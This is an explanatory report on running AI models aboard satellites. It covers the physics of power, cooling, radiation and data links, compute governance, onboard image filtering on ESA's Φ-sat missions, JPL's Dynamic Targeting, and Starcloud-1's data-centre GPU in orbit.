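# AI computing on satellites: the hardware in orbit, what it can do and who can govern it

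## How a computer works in orbit, and why governments watch computing power

AI computing in orbit means running artificial-intelligence models on processors aboard spacecraft instead of on the ground. A chip that draws a few watts can sort photographs on the satellite that took them, and companies have proposed fleets of thousands of satellites that would work together as a data centre. Most of this activity, flown or planned, is in low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km above the surface, where a satellite typically circles the planet in about an hour and a half.

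The attraction of computing in orbit is electricity. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, cites US assessments that put data centres' consumption at 176 TWh in 2023 and project 325 to 580 TWh for 2028. On the ground, new data centres are often held up more by the wait for grid connections, transmission lines and equipment than by a shortage of energy. A satellite with solar panels avoids that wait, but heat, radiation, communication and repair limit it more than they limit a data centre on a power grid.

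Those limits affect training and inference differently. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that make it up, by passing large amounts of data through it. For the largest language models, this takes very many chips working together for months. Inference runs the finished model to get an answer, and a small model needs only one chip. Both usually run on AI accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

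### Three kinds of system

The oldest and simplest arrangement is the edge processor, a small, low-power chip that runs AI models on data from the satellite's own sensors. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Φ-sat-1, a European Space Agency mission whose onboard model discarded poor or cloud-covered images before transmission, saving limited radio capacity. Such systems typically run one model for one task on one satellite.

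A satellite can also carry a data-centre chip. According to *Space-CIM* (2026), a paper on heat-tolerant chip design, an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, has been used in space for the first time, for jobs that included training nanoGPT, a small language model. Work of this size needs no fast connection to other satellites, but it is limited to what one spacecraft can power and cool.

In a linked cluster, many satellites with accelerators share one job over laser connections. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, a Google paper (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), outlines a cluster of 81 satellites flying in formation within a radius of 1 km. Companies have proposed far larger fleets. According to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026), SpaceX has filed with the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellites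 in the United States, for one million data-centre satellites, the start-up Starcloud for up to 88,000 and Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, for 51,600. A filing costs far less than a satellite, so these figures indicate little beyond the companies' ambitions.

The term "orbital data centre" means any satellite, or group of linked satellites, whose main purpose is computing for others. It does not include a camera satellite with an edge processor.

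### Power

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,361 W to every square metre that faces the Sun. Solar cells turn between a sixth and a third of that into electricity. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) estimates 363 W per square metre for a thin 27%-efficient cell at 70 °C. At that rate, a single 700 W accelerator needs nearly 2 square metres of panel, not counting the power for its memory, the radios and the rest of the spacecraft.

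Estimates of how much computing a satellite can support therefore depend heavily on the type of solar cell assumed. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026), a study from Eindhoven, assumes 400 W per square metre of panel, so the 250 square metres on SpaceX's Starlink V3 internet satellite would supply 100 kW. It treats one such satellite as roughly equal to one modern rack of AI servers, which draws 120 kW. Gaalema and colleagues assume cheaper silicon cells for the same satellite and estimate 59.7 kW, about half of what the rack draws.

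Night is the other difficulty. On an ordinary orbit at 550 km, each lap takes 95 minutes, and the Earth's shadow can cover up to 35.6 of them. The computer then runs on batteries, and the panels must refill those batteries during the sunlit part while also carrying the normal load. Turyshev's formula for the panel output required in sunlight is

P × [1 + (1 − f) / (f × η)]

where P is the load, f the fraction of the orbit in sunlight and η the share of stored energy that comes back out of the battery. With f at 0.628, the worst case at this height, and η at 0.9, the bracket comes to 1.66. The satellite needs two-thirds more solar panel than its load alone would suggest, plus a battery that can deliver about 590 Wh for every kilowatt of load, up to 27,000 times in five years.

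Continuous computing can shorten the life of a satellite's battery. Li and colleagues logged power and temperature for about four months on BUPT-1, a small research satellite at about 490 km. Normal operation drained its battery by a daily average of 16%. Several days of continuous computing raised that to about 35%, past the design limit of 30%. They estimate that draining the battery by 30% instead of 25% shortens its life by roughly a quarter.

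This is why nearly every serious proposal for large-scale computing uses the dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit. The Earth bulges at the equator, and the extra pull slowly rotates the plane of an inclined orbit. At the right height and tilt, the plane turns exactly once a year and keeps pace with the Sun. If it also lies along the line between day and night, the satellite stays in sunlight almost all the time. Turyshev lists an eclipse of approximately zero minutes for this orbit at 600 km, so f is close to 1 and the battery penalty nearly disappears. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put the yearly solar energy at up to eight times what a panel on the ground at middle latitudes receives. BUPT-1 is also in a sun-synchronous orbit, but it still passes through shadow because its plane does not follow the day-night line closely enough. The drawback of the dawn-dusk orbit is a longer delay to some places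 on the ground.

### Heat

Almost every watt that enters a chip leaves it as heat. On the ground, air or water carries the heat away. In a vacuum the only way to lose it for good is to emit it as infrared light from a surface, a panel that engineers call a radiator. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power:

P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

P is the power in watts. The emissivity ε, between 0 and 1, is the ratio of the power the surface radiates to the power a perfect emitter would radiate at the same temperature. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. A is the emitting area in square metres, and T is the absolute temperature in kelvin.

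A radiator at 60 °C (333 K) with an emissivity of 0.9 emits 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 333⁴, or about 630 W, from each square metre of surface. A 700 W chip therefore needs 700 / 630 = 1.11 square metres of emitting surface to shed its heat. Since a flat panel radiates from both faces, a square panel about 75 cm on a side (0.56 square metres) is enough.

Unlike this ideal radiator, a real one also absorbs heat from the Sun, from sunlight that the Earth reflects and from the Earth's own infrared glow, and it has to emit that heat too. If the absorbed heat amounts to a fifth of what the panel emits, the area grows by 25%, to 0.70 square metres. At two-fifths it grows by 67%, to 0.93. The amount absorbed depends heavily on where the radiator points. In the layout of Gaalema and colleagues, with the radiator facing away from the Sun in a dawn-dusk orbit, the Earth's infrared adds only about 34 W per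 square metre at 600 km and 14 W at 2,000 km. A radiator that faced the Sun and absorbed a tenth of its light would take in 136 W per square metre.

The heat a radiator emits rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so running it hotter is the most effective way to shrink it. A 10% increase in kelvin cuts the area by almost a third. But the radiator must stay cooler than the chip, because the heat has to pass through the chip's package, a cold plate and a coolant loop, and the temperature drops at each step. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that coolant at 60 °C is about the limit before an Nvidia data-centre GPU has to slow down to stay under 105 °C inside. They extrapolated this from published figures for coolant at 45 °C and have no measurements. Van Berkel's calculation uses 370 K (97 °C), a chip temperature taken from a post by Elon Musk, and leaves out emissivity and the temperature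 drop between chip and radiator. For a 40 kW satellite he gets a two-sided panel of 19 square metres. With the radiator at 60 °C and an emissivity of 0.9, the same satellite needs 32 square metres.

Gaalema and colleagues instead spread a cool radiator, at about 35 °C, across the whole back of the solar array. A cooler radiator needs far more area, but the array already provides it. They estimate that a language model uses a third more energy per word-piece with coolant at 60 °C than at 35 °C.

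Large systems need large surfaces whatever design is chosen. For 1 MW of computing, which is about eight racks, Turyshev's base case has 2,500 square metres of radiator and 5,640 square metres of solar panel, together more than a football pitch. Debris and micrometeoroids make holes in surfaces that large. If φ is the number of penetrating hits per square metre per year, a radiator of area A has a probability of e^(−φAt) of going t years without one, and this probability falls quickly as A grows. A big radiator that carries coolant therefore needs separate sections and shut-off valves, which add mass.

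Measurements from the satellite BUPT-1 show that a chip's rating is a poor guide to how long it can run in orbit. BUPT-1 carried two small AI accelerators and two hobbyist-class computers, all far less powerful than a data-centre GPU. Its outer surface had a temperature limit of 30 °C. One accelerator at full load reached that limit after about nine hours. With two running together, the surface reached it in roughly forty minutes, the operating system killed one task soon after, and the satellite cut power to the other device at about 110 minutes. In a separate trial, a two-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images heated its processor from 45 °C to the shutdown point of 55 °C in 48 seconds. A satellite designed around its radiators would do better than BUPT-1, which was a twelve-litre research craft.

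### Radiation

High-energy protons and other charged particles constantly pass through a satellite, harming its chips both suddenly and through slow wear.

The most common sudden event is the single-event upset. A particle leaves a trail of free charge in the silicon, and if enough of it collects in one memory cell, the stored bit flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), a paper on fault-tolerant accelerators, quotes about 4.66 × 10⁻⁹ upsets per bit per day for one commercial type of memory in geostationary orbit, 36,000 km up. At that rate, a gigabyte would have about 37 flipped bits a day. Rates differ a lot by orbit and by chip, so this figure gives only a sense of scale for low orbits. Latch-up is more dangerous because the strike opens a path for a large current that can destroy the part unless the power is cut quickly.

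An upset can make a computer give a wrong answer that looks like any other, which engineers call silent data corruption. This is worse than a crash, which is at least noticeable. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) put an unprotected image-recognition accelerator in a proton beam. In one episode, it assigned 39 inputs in a row to a category that none of the test images belonged to, while running at its normal speed.

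Google's team ran a similar test on a TPU and saw roughly one silent error for every 17 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation). They expect about 150 rad a year in their chosen orbit behind heavy shielding. That is roughly nine silent errors per chip per year, or about one in three million answers if the chip gives one answer a second. They judge this rate probably acceptable for inference but leave open whether it is acceptable for training. Training is riskier because an error can enter the model's parameters and stay there, rather than spoiling a single answer, and because a training job uses many chips at once. Ten thousand chips at that rate would produce about ten silent errors an hour.

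Total ionising dose damages a chip slowly, as charge builds up in its insulating layers over the years until it no longer works to specification. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google expect a dose of 750 rad over five years, while Turyshev gives about 5,000 rad over the same period for a 600 km dawn-dusk orbit. Most of the difference probably comes from shielding, since the Google figure assumes the equivalent of 10 mm of aluminium and Turyshev's about 3.5 mm. In Google's test, the TPU's high-bandwidth memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rad, though the rest of the chip ran correctly up to 15,000 rad. The memory's limit is therefore almost three times the expected five-year dose behind 10 mm of aluminium, but behind 3.5 mm the memory would reach that limit after about two years. The thicker shielding weighs 27 kg per square metre.

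Other defences cost time or silicon instead of mass. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the hardware spot and repair a flipped one. Repeated computation runs the same step two or three times and compares the results. For long jobs, software saves the state of the work at intervals, called checkpoints, and restarts from the last one after a fault. In Turyshev's model the share of time lost this way is

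c/τ + R × (r + τ/2)

with c the time one checkpoint takes, τ the interval between checkpoints, R the rate of faults and r the time to recover. Suppose a checkpoint takes one minute and happens hourly, and one fault a day takes ten minutes to clear. The loss is then about 4.4%, most of it recovery and repeated work. Chip makers also sell radiation-hardened processors, but as van Berkel points out, these lag several manufacturing generations behind and run slower, which rules them out for large-scale AI.

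It is unclear how much radiation errors matter in practice. Li and colleagues saw none in several months with ordinary commercial parts, and their tasks stopped because of overheating. This evidence comes from a few small processors in a low orbit, and silent errors are hard to notice, but it suggests that heat is a more immediate problem than radiation for small systems.

### Data links and repair

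A satellite in low orbit can communicate with a ground station only while it is above that station's horizon. BUPT-2, the sister craft of BUPT-1, gets four to six contacts a day of about ten minutes each, and its uplink carries tens to hundreds of kilobits per second. Li and colleagues calculate that sending up one complete image-recognition package, just under a gigabyte, would take 10.7 hours of transmission at 200 kilobits per second, spread over about two weeks of contacts. To avoid this, they transmit only the parts of the software that have changed.

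Lasers are much faster. Demonstrations from low orbit have reached 100 to 200 gigabits per second to the ground, but these are peak rates in good conditions, and the daily average is lower. Turyshev assumes that a satellite with a 100-gigabit laser has a ground station in view a fifth of the time, that the sky is clear half the time and that pointing and coding take 30% of the remaining capacity. That leaves an average of 7 gigabits per second, or about 76 TB a day. Four stations under different weather raise the average to 13.1 gigabits per second, and eight raise it to only 13.9, because by then the limit is how long the satellite is in view. He also assumes that satellites never have to wait for a station, which would not hold for thousands of them.

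Links between satellites matter most for clusters, because chips training one model together must exchange results at every step. Van Berkel cites a performance model in which communication takes 20% to 50% of the training time for GPT-3, a language model from 2020, even inside a data centre on the ground. Commercial lasers between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put the need at around 10 terabits per second, a hundred times the top of that range. They propose flying the satellites close together. Received light falls with the square of the distance, so at a few hundred metres enough arrives for the fast transceivers that data centres already use. They reached 800 gigabits per second in each direction on a laboratory bench, but nobody has yet published such a rate between free-flying satellites at that spacing.

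Nobody can replace a failed board or reseat a cable in orbit, except aboard a crewed station. Li and colleagues conclude that onboard software has to handle all recovery, with automatic restarts and fallback modes for the hours without ground contact. Turyshev's cost model also assumes no astronaut visits, only spare satellites and new launches, so each dead chip is a permanent loss of capacity with a monetary cost. Van Berkel gives low-orbit satellites a design life of about five years, after which they burn up in the atmosphere with their chips.

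### Why governments watch computing power

Compute governance means steering AI through knowledge or control of the chips and data centres it runs on ("compute" is short for computing power). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the standard account. AI's three technical inputs are data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data, an algorithm or a finished model at almost no cost while the original stays in place, but chips are physical objects that someone has to make, ship, power and cool.

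Sastry and colleagues list four properties of the computing power used for AI. Large-scale compute is detectable because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity in one place. It is excludable because a seller can refuse to deliver a chip and an owner can lock a customer out. It is quantifiable because chips have known speeds that others can check. Its supply chain is also extremely concentrated, with a handful of companies dominating chip design, chip fabrication and the production of the lithography machines used in fabrication.

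A 1 GW ground facility is highly visible. By van Berkel's figures, it holds about 8,000 racks, costs $35–60 billion to build and needs $14–18 billion of electrical equipment alone. The power company, the builders, the planning office and the chip supplier all know about it years in advance, so a government that wants to count such facilities can start with any of them.

The same paper sorts what a government might do with this knowledge into three categories. Visibility means knowing who is building what, through required reports from developers and cloud providers or an international register of AI chips. Allocation means changing who gets computing power, which governments already do through export controls and subsidies for domestic chip factories. Enforcement means making sure rules are followed, for instance through physical limits on how many chips can connect to each other, remote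 switches in the hardware, or a requirement that several parties approve a large training run. Functions built into a chip or server that report on its use or limit it are called hardware-enabled mechanisms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of these mechanisms, finds the approach feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice".

A training-compute threshold is the most common way to turn compute into a legal test. The law sets a number of arithmetic operations, and if training a model takes more than that, its developer takes on extra duties. In principle, the count is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can do per second, the share of that speed the job achieves, and the number of seconds it runs. A modern rack does about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, and large training runs achieve 40% to 70% of the nominal speed. If the threshold were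 10²⁵ operations, one rack running at 40% would cross it after about nineteen months, and a hundred racks would cross it in under six days. The total therefore doesn't show how large the machine was. It also can't be measured from outside the building, so the regulator depends on the records of the developer or the cloud provider.

There are good objections to relying on compute, and Sastry and colleagues raise several themselves. Better algorithms get the same ability out of fewer operations, so any fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. Some dangerous systems are small, such as specialised military models. Monitoring can expose private or commercial data and concentrate power in whoever does it, and strict controls give people a reason to evade them. Partly for these reasons, the paper recommends leaving small-scale computing alone, which would exempt practically every edge processor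 in orbit, while a large cluster would clearly fall within the intended scope.

An orbital data centre needs no grid connection, building permit or cooling water, so it lacks several of the traces that reveal a facility on the ground. But it still needs a launch, and its chips come from the same few manufacturers as everyone else's. A separate question is which government may give orders to its owner. *Space AI* (2025), a survey of AI in space, lists compliance across jurisdictions among the problems of orbital computing.

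## Edge processors on observation and relay satellites

A camera in low orbit can collect as much data in a few minutes as its satellite's radio can send in a day. Φsat-2, a shoebox-sized European Space Agency (ESA) satellite, takes images of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels in eight bands of visible and near-infrared light, and each pixel covers 4.75 m of ground. At 12 bits per value, one image is about 200 MB and shows a square some 19 km on a side, which the satellite crosses in under three seconds. If the radio sends 50 megabits per second and the satellite gets five ten-minute contacts a day, about as many as BUPT-2, one image takes 32 seconds to send and a day's contacts are enough for about 93 images. The camera could take that many in a little over four minutes.

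A satellite operator can take fewer pictures, or put a processor on board to select the pictures or extract the facts worth sending. According to Du (2025), onboard processing has become feasible because of small accelerators such as Intel's Myriad chips, Nvidia's Jetson modules and the XE platforms of the Irish company Ubotica.

### From one image to a short message

Software on Φsat-2 that looks for algae, oil and sediment in the sea is an example of the reduction. *Onboard Marine Anomaly Detection on Φsat-2* (Szywala, Goudemant and colleagues, 2026) describes each step and how long it takes.

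The software first cuts the image into 16,384 patches, each 32 pixels (about 150 m) across. A small classifier on an ordinary processor marks which pixels are sea, and the software drops patches with too little sea. This takes 0.2 milliseconds a patch, or about three seconds for the whole image. A neural network of about a million parameters then condenses each remaining patch from 8,192 numbers to 16. It runs on a Myriad 2 and takes 17 milliseconds a patch, nearly all of the total time. A statistical model of normal sea compares these 16 numbers with what it learned in training and gives the patch a score between 0 and 1. If the score is high enough, another classifier can label each pixel as sea, oil, algae or sediment. Szywala and colleagues estimate that processing an image takes about five minutes, based on timings on similar hardware on the ground.

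At one byte per score, the scores for the whole image take up 16 KB, about 1/12,000 the size of the original. The satellite could send them down in three milliseconds at its next ground contact, or immediately through a relay. Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6* that commercial satellite constellations can already carry notifications at kilobytes per second, around the clock. At 1 KB per second, sending the scores would take 16 seconds, and sending the raw image would take more than two days.

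The message can be as short as a single number. According to Zilberstein (2025), onboard analysis by the small satellite CogniSAT-6 showed on 2 November 2024 that 21% of an area near Valencia was under water. That number may be more useful to a rescue service than the picture if it arrives hours earlier.

A large reduction in data doesn't show that users can do without the rest. *Which Workloads Belong in Orbit?* (Singh, 2026) reports a ground test that cut ten satellite scenes from 31.46 MB to under 0.1 MB, and their transmission time at 50 megabits per second from 5.03 seconds to 0.014. But the output contained only cloud outlines, with nothing about the land between them. The clouds came from a classification supplied with the images, so the test didn't involve a learned model. In another test, 306 MB of overlapping images became 1.57 MB of height data, a reduction of 99.49%, but only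 about 11% of the pixels gave a usable height.

### Φ-sat: deleting cloudy pictures

Φ-sat-1, launched in September 2020, used its processor for the simpler task of deleting cloudy images. *CloudScout* (Giuffrida, Diana and colleagues, 2020) describes the model, a small image-recognition network that runs on a Myriad 2. It takes up 2.1 MB, draws an average of 1.8 W and processes a tile 30 km on a side in 325 milliseconds. The satellite discards a tile if the model classifies at least 70% of it as cloud.

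Before launch, the model was right on 92% of simulated images, which the team had made from pictures from ESA's Sentinel-2 satellites. That figure probably overstates the model's accuracy somewhat, because it covers all 43,092 images in the dataset, including the 26,834 used for training. The team's priority was to keep good pictures, so it doubled the training penalty for calling a clear image cloudy. As a result, the model would have deleted about 1.7% of the clear images and kept 17% of the cloudy ones.

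It did much worse on 24 images chosen to be difficult, with snow, ice or salt lakes, and got eight wrong. It gave a 99% probability of cloud to a view of the icy Aral Sea that was 35% cloud, so the satellite would have deleted it. It gave a 1% probability of cloud to a scene at Bonneville under thick fog.

In October 2020, ESA (2020) announced that the first data from orbit showed images correctly sorted into cloudy and clear. eeNews Europe's *First satellite with AI on board uses Intel chip* reported that the satellite at first kept every image along with the model's classification, so that people on the ground could check the results.

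Deleting cloudy images brings a modest gain. In the test data, the model removed about a third of all images. NASA JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025) reports that clouds get in the way up to two-thirds of the time, so a perfect filter could at most triple the number of useful pictures a radio delivers. For the camera described above, that means about 13 minutes of imaging a day instead of four. Much larger savings require sending something other than pictures.

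Φsat-2, launched in August 2024 with the same type of chip, does more of that, running several applications that include detectors for ships, wildfires and marine pollution. ESA's *Φsat-2 begins science phase for AI Earth images* (2025) reports that it began delivering science data in 2025 after nine months of commissioning. The mission has since been extended. Its marine software is the best-documented case of what can go wrong.

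Szywala and colleagues had to train their models before the camera had taken any pictures, so they too used simulated images based on Sentinel-2. On these images, the models did reasonably well at detecting algae and sediment, with F1 scores of 72% and 60%, but scored 3% for oil. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of real cases found. Oil is easier to see in short-wave infrared, which the camera doesn't record, and the team had trouble marking the slicks reliably in the training images.

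The software then gave the same labels in the satellite's computing environment as it had on the ground for all but 0.04% of pixels. But on a real image, it flagged large areas of normal sea as anomalous and labelled most of them sediment. The simulated images had been in different units of brightness from the real ones, and Sentinel-2's pixels are 10 to 60 m across instead of 4.75 m, problems that a check that the program runs correctly could not have caught.

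The team retrained the models on 16 real images and tested them on eight others, leaving out oil. Each stage now has an F1 score above 94%. The team rightly urges caution. Only two of the eight test images contained algae or sediment, and the new scoring accepts either answer where the experts were unsure. The team also tested each stage as if the one before it had made no mistakes. As of October 2026, they had not uploaded the retrained version to the satellite.

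### Dynamic Targeting: choosing where to point

A cloud filter saves storage and radio time, but only after the satellite has used its pass over a target to take a useless picture. Dynamic Targeting, a technique from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), checks for clouds before the satellite reaches the target. JPL first flew it in July 2025 on CogniSAT-6, a shoebox-sized satellite with a Myriad X, the successor to the Myriad 2. Ubotica supplied the payload, and the British company Open Cosmos built and operates the spacecraft.

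The time available is how long the satellite takes to reach the ground its camera sees ahead. A satellite at height h that tilts its camera forward by an angle θ sees ground about h × tan θ ahead. At 500 km and 45°, that is 500 km, which takes 67 seconds at 7.5 km per second. The exact figure is 74 seconds, because the Earth curves away and the point beneath the satellite moves a little more slowly than the satellite. At the same height, a 40° tilt gives 60 seconds and a 50° tilt gives 90.

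CogniSAT-6 has only one camera, so it has to use some of that time to tilt forward and back. The sequence is as follows:

1. The satellite tilts forward, takes a picture and moves it to the processor.
2. While the satellite tilts back, a neural network on the Myriad X classifies the picture for cloud.
3. The software adds up the cloud in windows across the satellite's path and picks the clearest window.
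4. It looks up the sideways roll for that window in a table that engineers computed on the ground.
5. The satellite rolls and takes the real picture, or cancels it if the view is cloudy.

Several of these steps needed workarounds. The camera normally takes minutes to transfer its data, so the software reads only a sample of the pixels from a single band. Using one band also helps because the camera records its bands one after another, and at a steep tilt they no longer line up. The Earth also turns under the satellite by up to 42 km in 90 seconds at the equator, more than twice the width of a Φsat-2 image, so the team calculates a correction to the roll in advance.

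JPL said cloud avoidance was "now proven" after the first test. The flight report by Chien and colleagues supports the narrower claim that the whole sequence works in orbit within the time available. It gives no figures for the classifier's accuracy or power use, or for how many more clear pictures the satellite took, and that last figure is the one that matters to a scientist. The basic idea is not new. Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025) note in an earlier paper, *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft*, that Japan's GOSAT-2 already steers its main instrument around clouds with the help of a separate camera. JPL's contribution was to use a learned model on a tiny satellite that had no such camera.

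Few satellites can do this at the moment because sensors that can turn quickly enough are rare, according to *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (2025), a study of how to target volcanic plumes. One way round this is for one satellite to alert another. Byrne (2026) reports in *Ubotica and Open Cosmos collaborate with NASA JPL* that JPL's follow-on project, Federated Autonomous Measurement (FAME), aims to link more than 50 spacecraft from different operators. One of them is CogniSAT-6, which its operators now call Hammer and which was still working in April 2026. Irish Tech News expected the flights to begin with six spacecraft in summer 2026.

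### Relays, the space station and military satellites

A relay satellite could in principle process other satellites' images on their way to the ground. Kepler Communications, a Canadian company, is building a network of relay satellites with laser links. Even over a slow commercial laser link, a 200 MB image would reach the relay in under two seconds. The camera satellite would avoid carrying the chip and dealing with its heat, but it would need a laser terminal. Starcloud's work on radar images and China's Three-Body Computing Constellation also process satellite data in orbit, with far more powerful hardware than a Myriad.

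Some of the groundwork took place on the International Space Station. Hewlett Packard Enterprise sent ordinary commercial servers there in 2017 and a successor, Spaceborne Computer-2, in 2021. Conditions on the station are much easier for a computer than those on a small satellite, because the station provides power and cooling and has a crew who can replace parts. In 2022, JPL and Ubotica used the station to run algorithms like those in Dynamic Targeting on the type of processor that CogniSAT-6 carries.

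Armed forces have a strong reason to process data on board, because a missile warning loses its value within minutes. The US Space Development Agency, part of the Space Force, is building a network of laser-linked satellites in low orbit for missile tracking and military communication. If one of these satellites works out a missile's track itself, it needs to pass on only a few numbers. Civilian satellites are already close to some military uses, because the Φsat-2 software that looks for illegal fishing, for example, works by finding ships.

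### What the ground loses

ESA's experience with Φsat-2 is a strong argument against sending down only results. ESA originally planned for the satellite to process images on board and send down what the applications found. During commissioning, the team began giving users a full collection of corrected images as well, because developers needed them to build and train their software. The team could see that the marine detector was wrong, and retrain it, only because real images had reached the ground.

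Deleting images also makes a filter's errors hard to find, because nobody sees the good pictures it throws away. Φ-sat-1 avoided this problem at first by keeping every image, and an operator could keep checking afterwards by sending down a random sample of the rejects. A score can also set the order in which images are sent down, so that doubtful ones wait for spare capacity instead of being deleted. Szywala and colleagues intend their scores for this use and for alerts.

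Even a picture that really is cloudy can be useful. Giuffrida and colleagues point out that software on the ground can sometimes reconstruct what lies under a cloud from images of the same place on other dates, but not if the satellite has deleted the picture. They suggested marking the cloud pixel by pixel and painting it plain white, which compresses to almost nothing, while keeping the rest. *The Φ-Sat-1 mission* (Giuffrida, Fanucci and Meoni, 2021) describes a version of CloudScout that did mark clouds within an image.

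### Updating a model in orbit

Operators usually improve a model in orbit by downloading images, retraining on the ground and uploading the new parameters. Small models are easy to upload, so ESA required CloudScout to fit in 5 MB. At 200 kilobits per second, the 2.1 MB model would take 84 seconds to send, well within one contact. Operators can make some changes without a new model, such as adjusting the thresholds of Φsat-2's cloud detector on request, according to ESA's *AI for cloud detection*.

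For the marine detector, the slow part was getting the right images and having experts label them. More than two years after launch, the corrected models were still on the ground.

Training on the satellite would shorten the loop, but Joukhadar (2026) says in *Flight Demonstration of On Orbit Model Adaptation* that this is rare. ESA Φ-lab's *World breakthrough in onboard AI model training presented by Φ-lab at IGARSS* describes one experiment, in which researchers from Oxford University and the company Trillium Technologies trained a cloud detector aboard a spacecraft of the Italian company D-Orbit. Joukhadar explains that the spacecraft trained only a tiny final layer on top of a fixed network, using Sentinel-2 tiles that the researchers had prepared beforehand, so the achievement was smaller than ESA's title suggests. Learning from the satellite's own new pictures would be much harder,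 because nobody in orbit can label them.

### When a faster link is enough

Better downlinks would remove much of the need to filter. Φsat-2's camera would produce about 6 TB a day if it ran continuously, while Turyshev's 100-gigabit laser could deliver 76 TB a day. A satellite with that laser could send down every picture it took, including the cloudy ones, and leave the analysis to computers on the ground, which are larger, cheaper and repairable. A shoebox-sized satellite may not have the room or power for such a laser, but a larger one could carry it.

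Whether a satellite needs to select data on board depends on its sensor. CogniSAT-6's camera can choose from 442 narrow bands and records up to 32 at a time. If a camera recorded all 442 at Φsat-2's resolution and image width, it would produce about 55 times as much data as Φsat-2, or over 300 TB a day if it ran continuously. That is several times what the laser could carry, so the satellite would have to select data on board, though it could simply follow a list of bands and places.

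Getting results sooner is a better reason to process data onboard than sending less of it down. A satellite with a fast laser still has to wait for a ground station and a clear sky, but it can send a flood warning of a few bytes through a radio relay straight away. Dynamic Targeting has the tightest deadline, with an answer needed within 60 to 90 seconds. Doing that work on the ground would require a fast two-way connection at any moment of the satellite's orbit.

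Even here, some of the information could come from other satellites. *Dynamic Targeting of Satellite Observations Using Supplemental Geostationary Satellite Data* (2026) tests, in simulation, the use of images from weather satellites 36,000 km up to extend a low-orbit satellite's view ahead. Because the weather satellites watch the same part of the Earth all the time, the low-orbit satellite could have a rough cloud map long before its own camera could see the area, and would need its processor only for the final adjustment.

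## Starcloud-1, the first data-centre GPU in orbit

In November 2025 Starcloud, a start-up in Redmond, Washington, launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a chip that companies on the ground buy by the thousand to train and run language models. The H100 can draw several hundred watts, while the Myriad 2 chip that sorted pictures on Φ-sat-1 draws about two. Starcloud wants to sell computing from orbit, and its first satellite tested whether an ordinary data-centre chip would work there.

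### The satellite

Starcloud-1 weighs 60 kg and is about the size of a small fridge, according to NVIDIA's pre-launch article *How Starcloud Is Bringing Data Centers to Outer Space*. A SpaceX Falcon 9 launched it at 05:09 UTC on 2 November 2025 and released it a little over an hour later, according to the *STARCLOUD-1* entry in SatNOGS, a volunteer-run satellite database. Payload, a space-industry newsletter, counted 18 payloads on the flight.

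Starcloud-1 shared a rocket, which is cheap but meant accepting the orbit on offer. It circles about 500 km up on a path tilted 45.4° to the equator, according to the tracking page *Spacecraft information*. The near-constant sunlight that is Starcloud's main argument for computing in space requires a sun-synchronous orbit, which at that height needs a tilt of about 97°. Starcloud-1 instead spends up to 36 minutes of each 95-minute orbit in the Earth's shadow.

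Philip Johnston, Starcloud's co-founder and chief executive, describes Starcloud-1 in McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space* as a roughly one-kilowatt satellite with five GPUs, of which the H100 is the most powerful. The most power-hungry version of the H100 draws up to 700 W. With this much shadow, Turyshev's formula requires the panels to produce about 1.67 times the load in sunlight, or 1,170 W for that one chip. If the kilowatt is the panels' output, they could not keep such a chip at full power around the clock. Nvidia also sells a 350 W version, which would need about 590 W from the panels.

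Cooling is a tighter limit. In *Greetings, Earthlings*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, Johnston said Starcloud had submerged the motherboard, power electronics and GPU in a phase-change material, which absorbs heat as it melts. He said the system can't run continuously. Once all the material has melted, the chip must slow down or stop until the material has radiated its heat away and solidified. Johnston didn't name the material, but paraffin wax, which is commonly used, absorbs about 200 kJ per kilogram as it melts. A 700 W chip running for an hour produces 2.5 MJ of heat, enough to melt about 12.6 kg of wax, a fifth of the satellite's mass. The design is good for short demonstrations but would not suit a data centre.

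Starcloud has disclosed less about the shielding. It tested its chips on the ground with protons at a cyclotron in Knoxville and with heavy ions at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Johnston said that 24 hours in a beam can simulate five years of radiation in orbit. Starcloud used the results to choose shielding and software to protect against flipped bits. When the interviewers asked Johnston what had surprised him, he called the findings "core IP" and gave no details.

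### Gemma and nanoGPT

In December 2025 Starcloud announced that the satellite had run one of Google's Gemma models. Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2025) reprints one of the model's first messages, which opened with "Greetings, Earthlings!" and called the planet a collection of blue and green. Starcloud's mission page says the satellite ran "a version of Gemini", which overstates the achievement, because Gemma is a separate family of smaller models that anyone can download. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, referred to Gemma in his congratulations.

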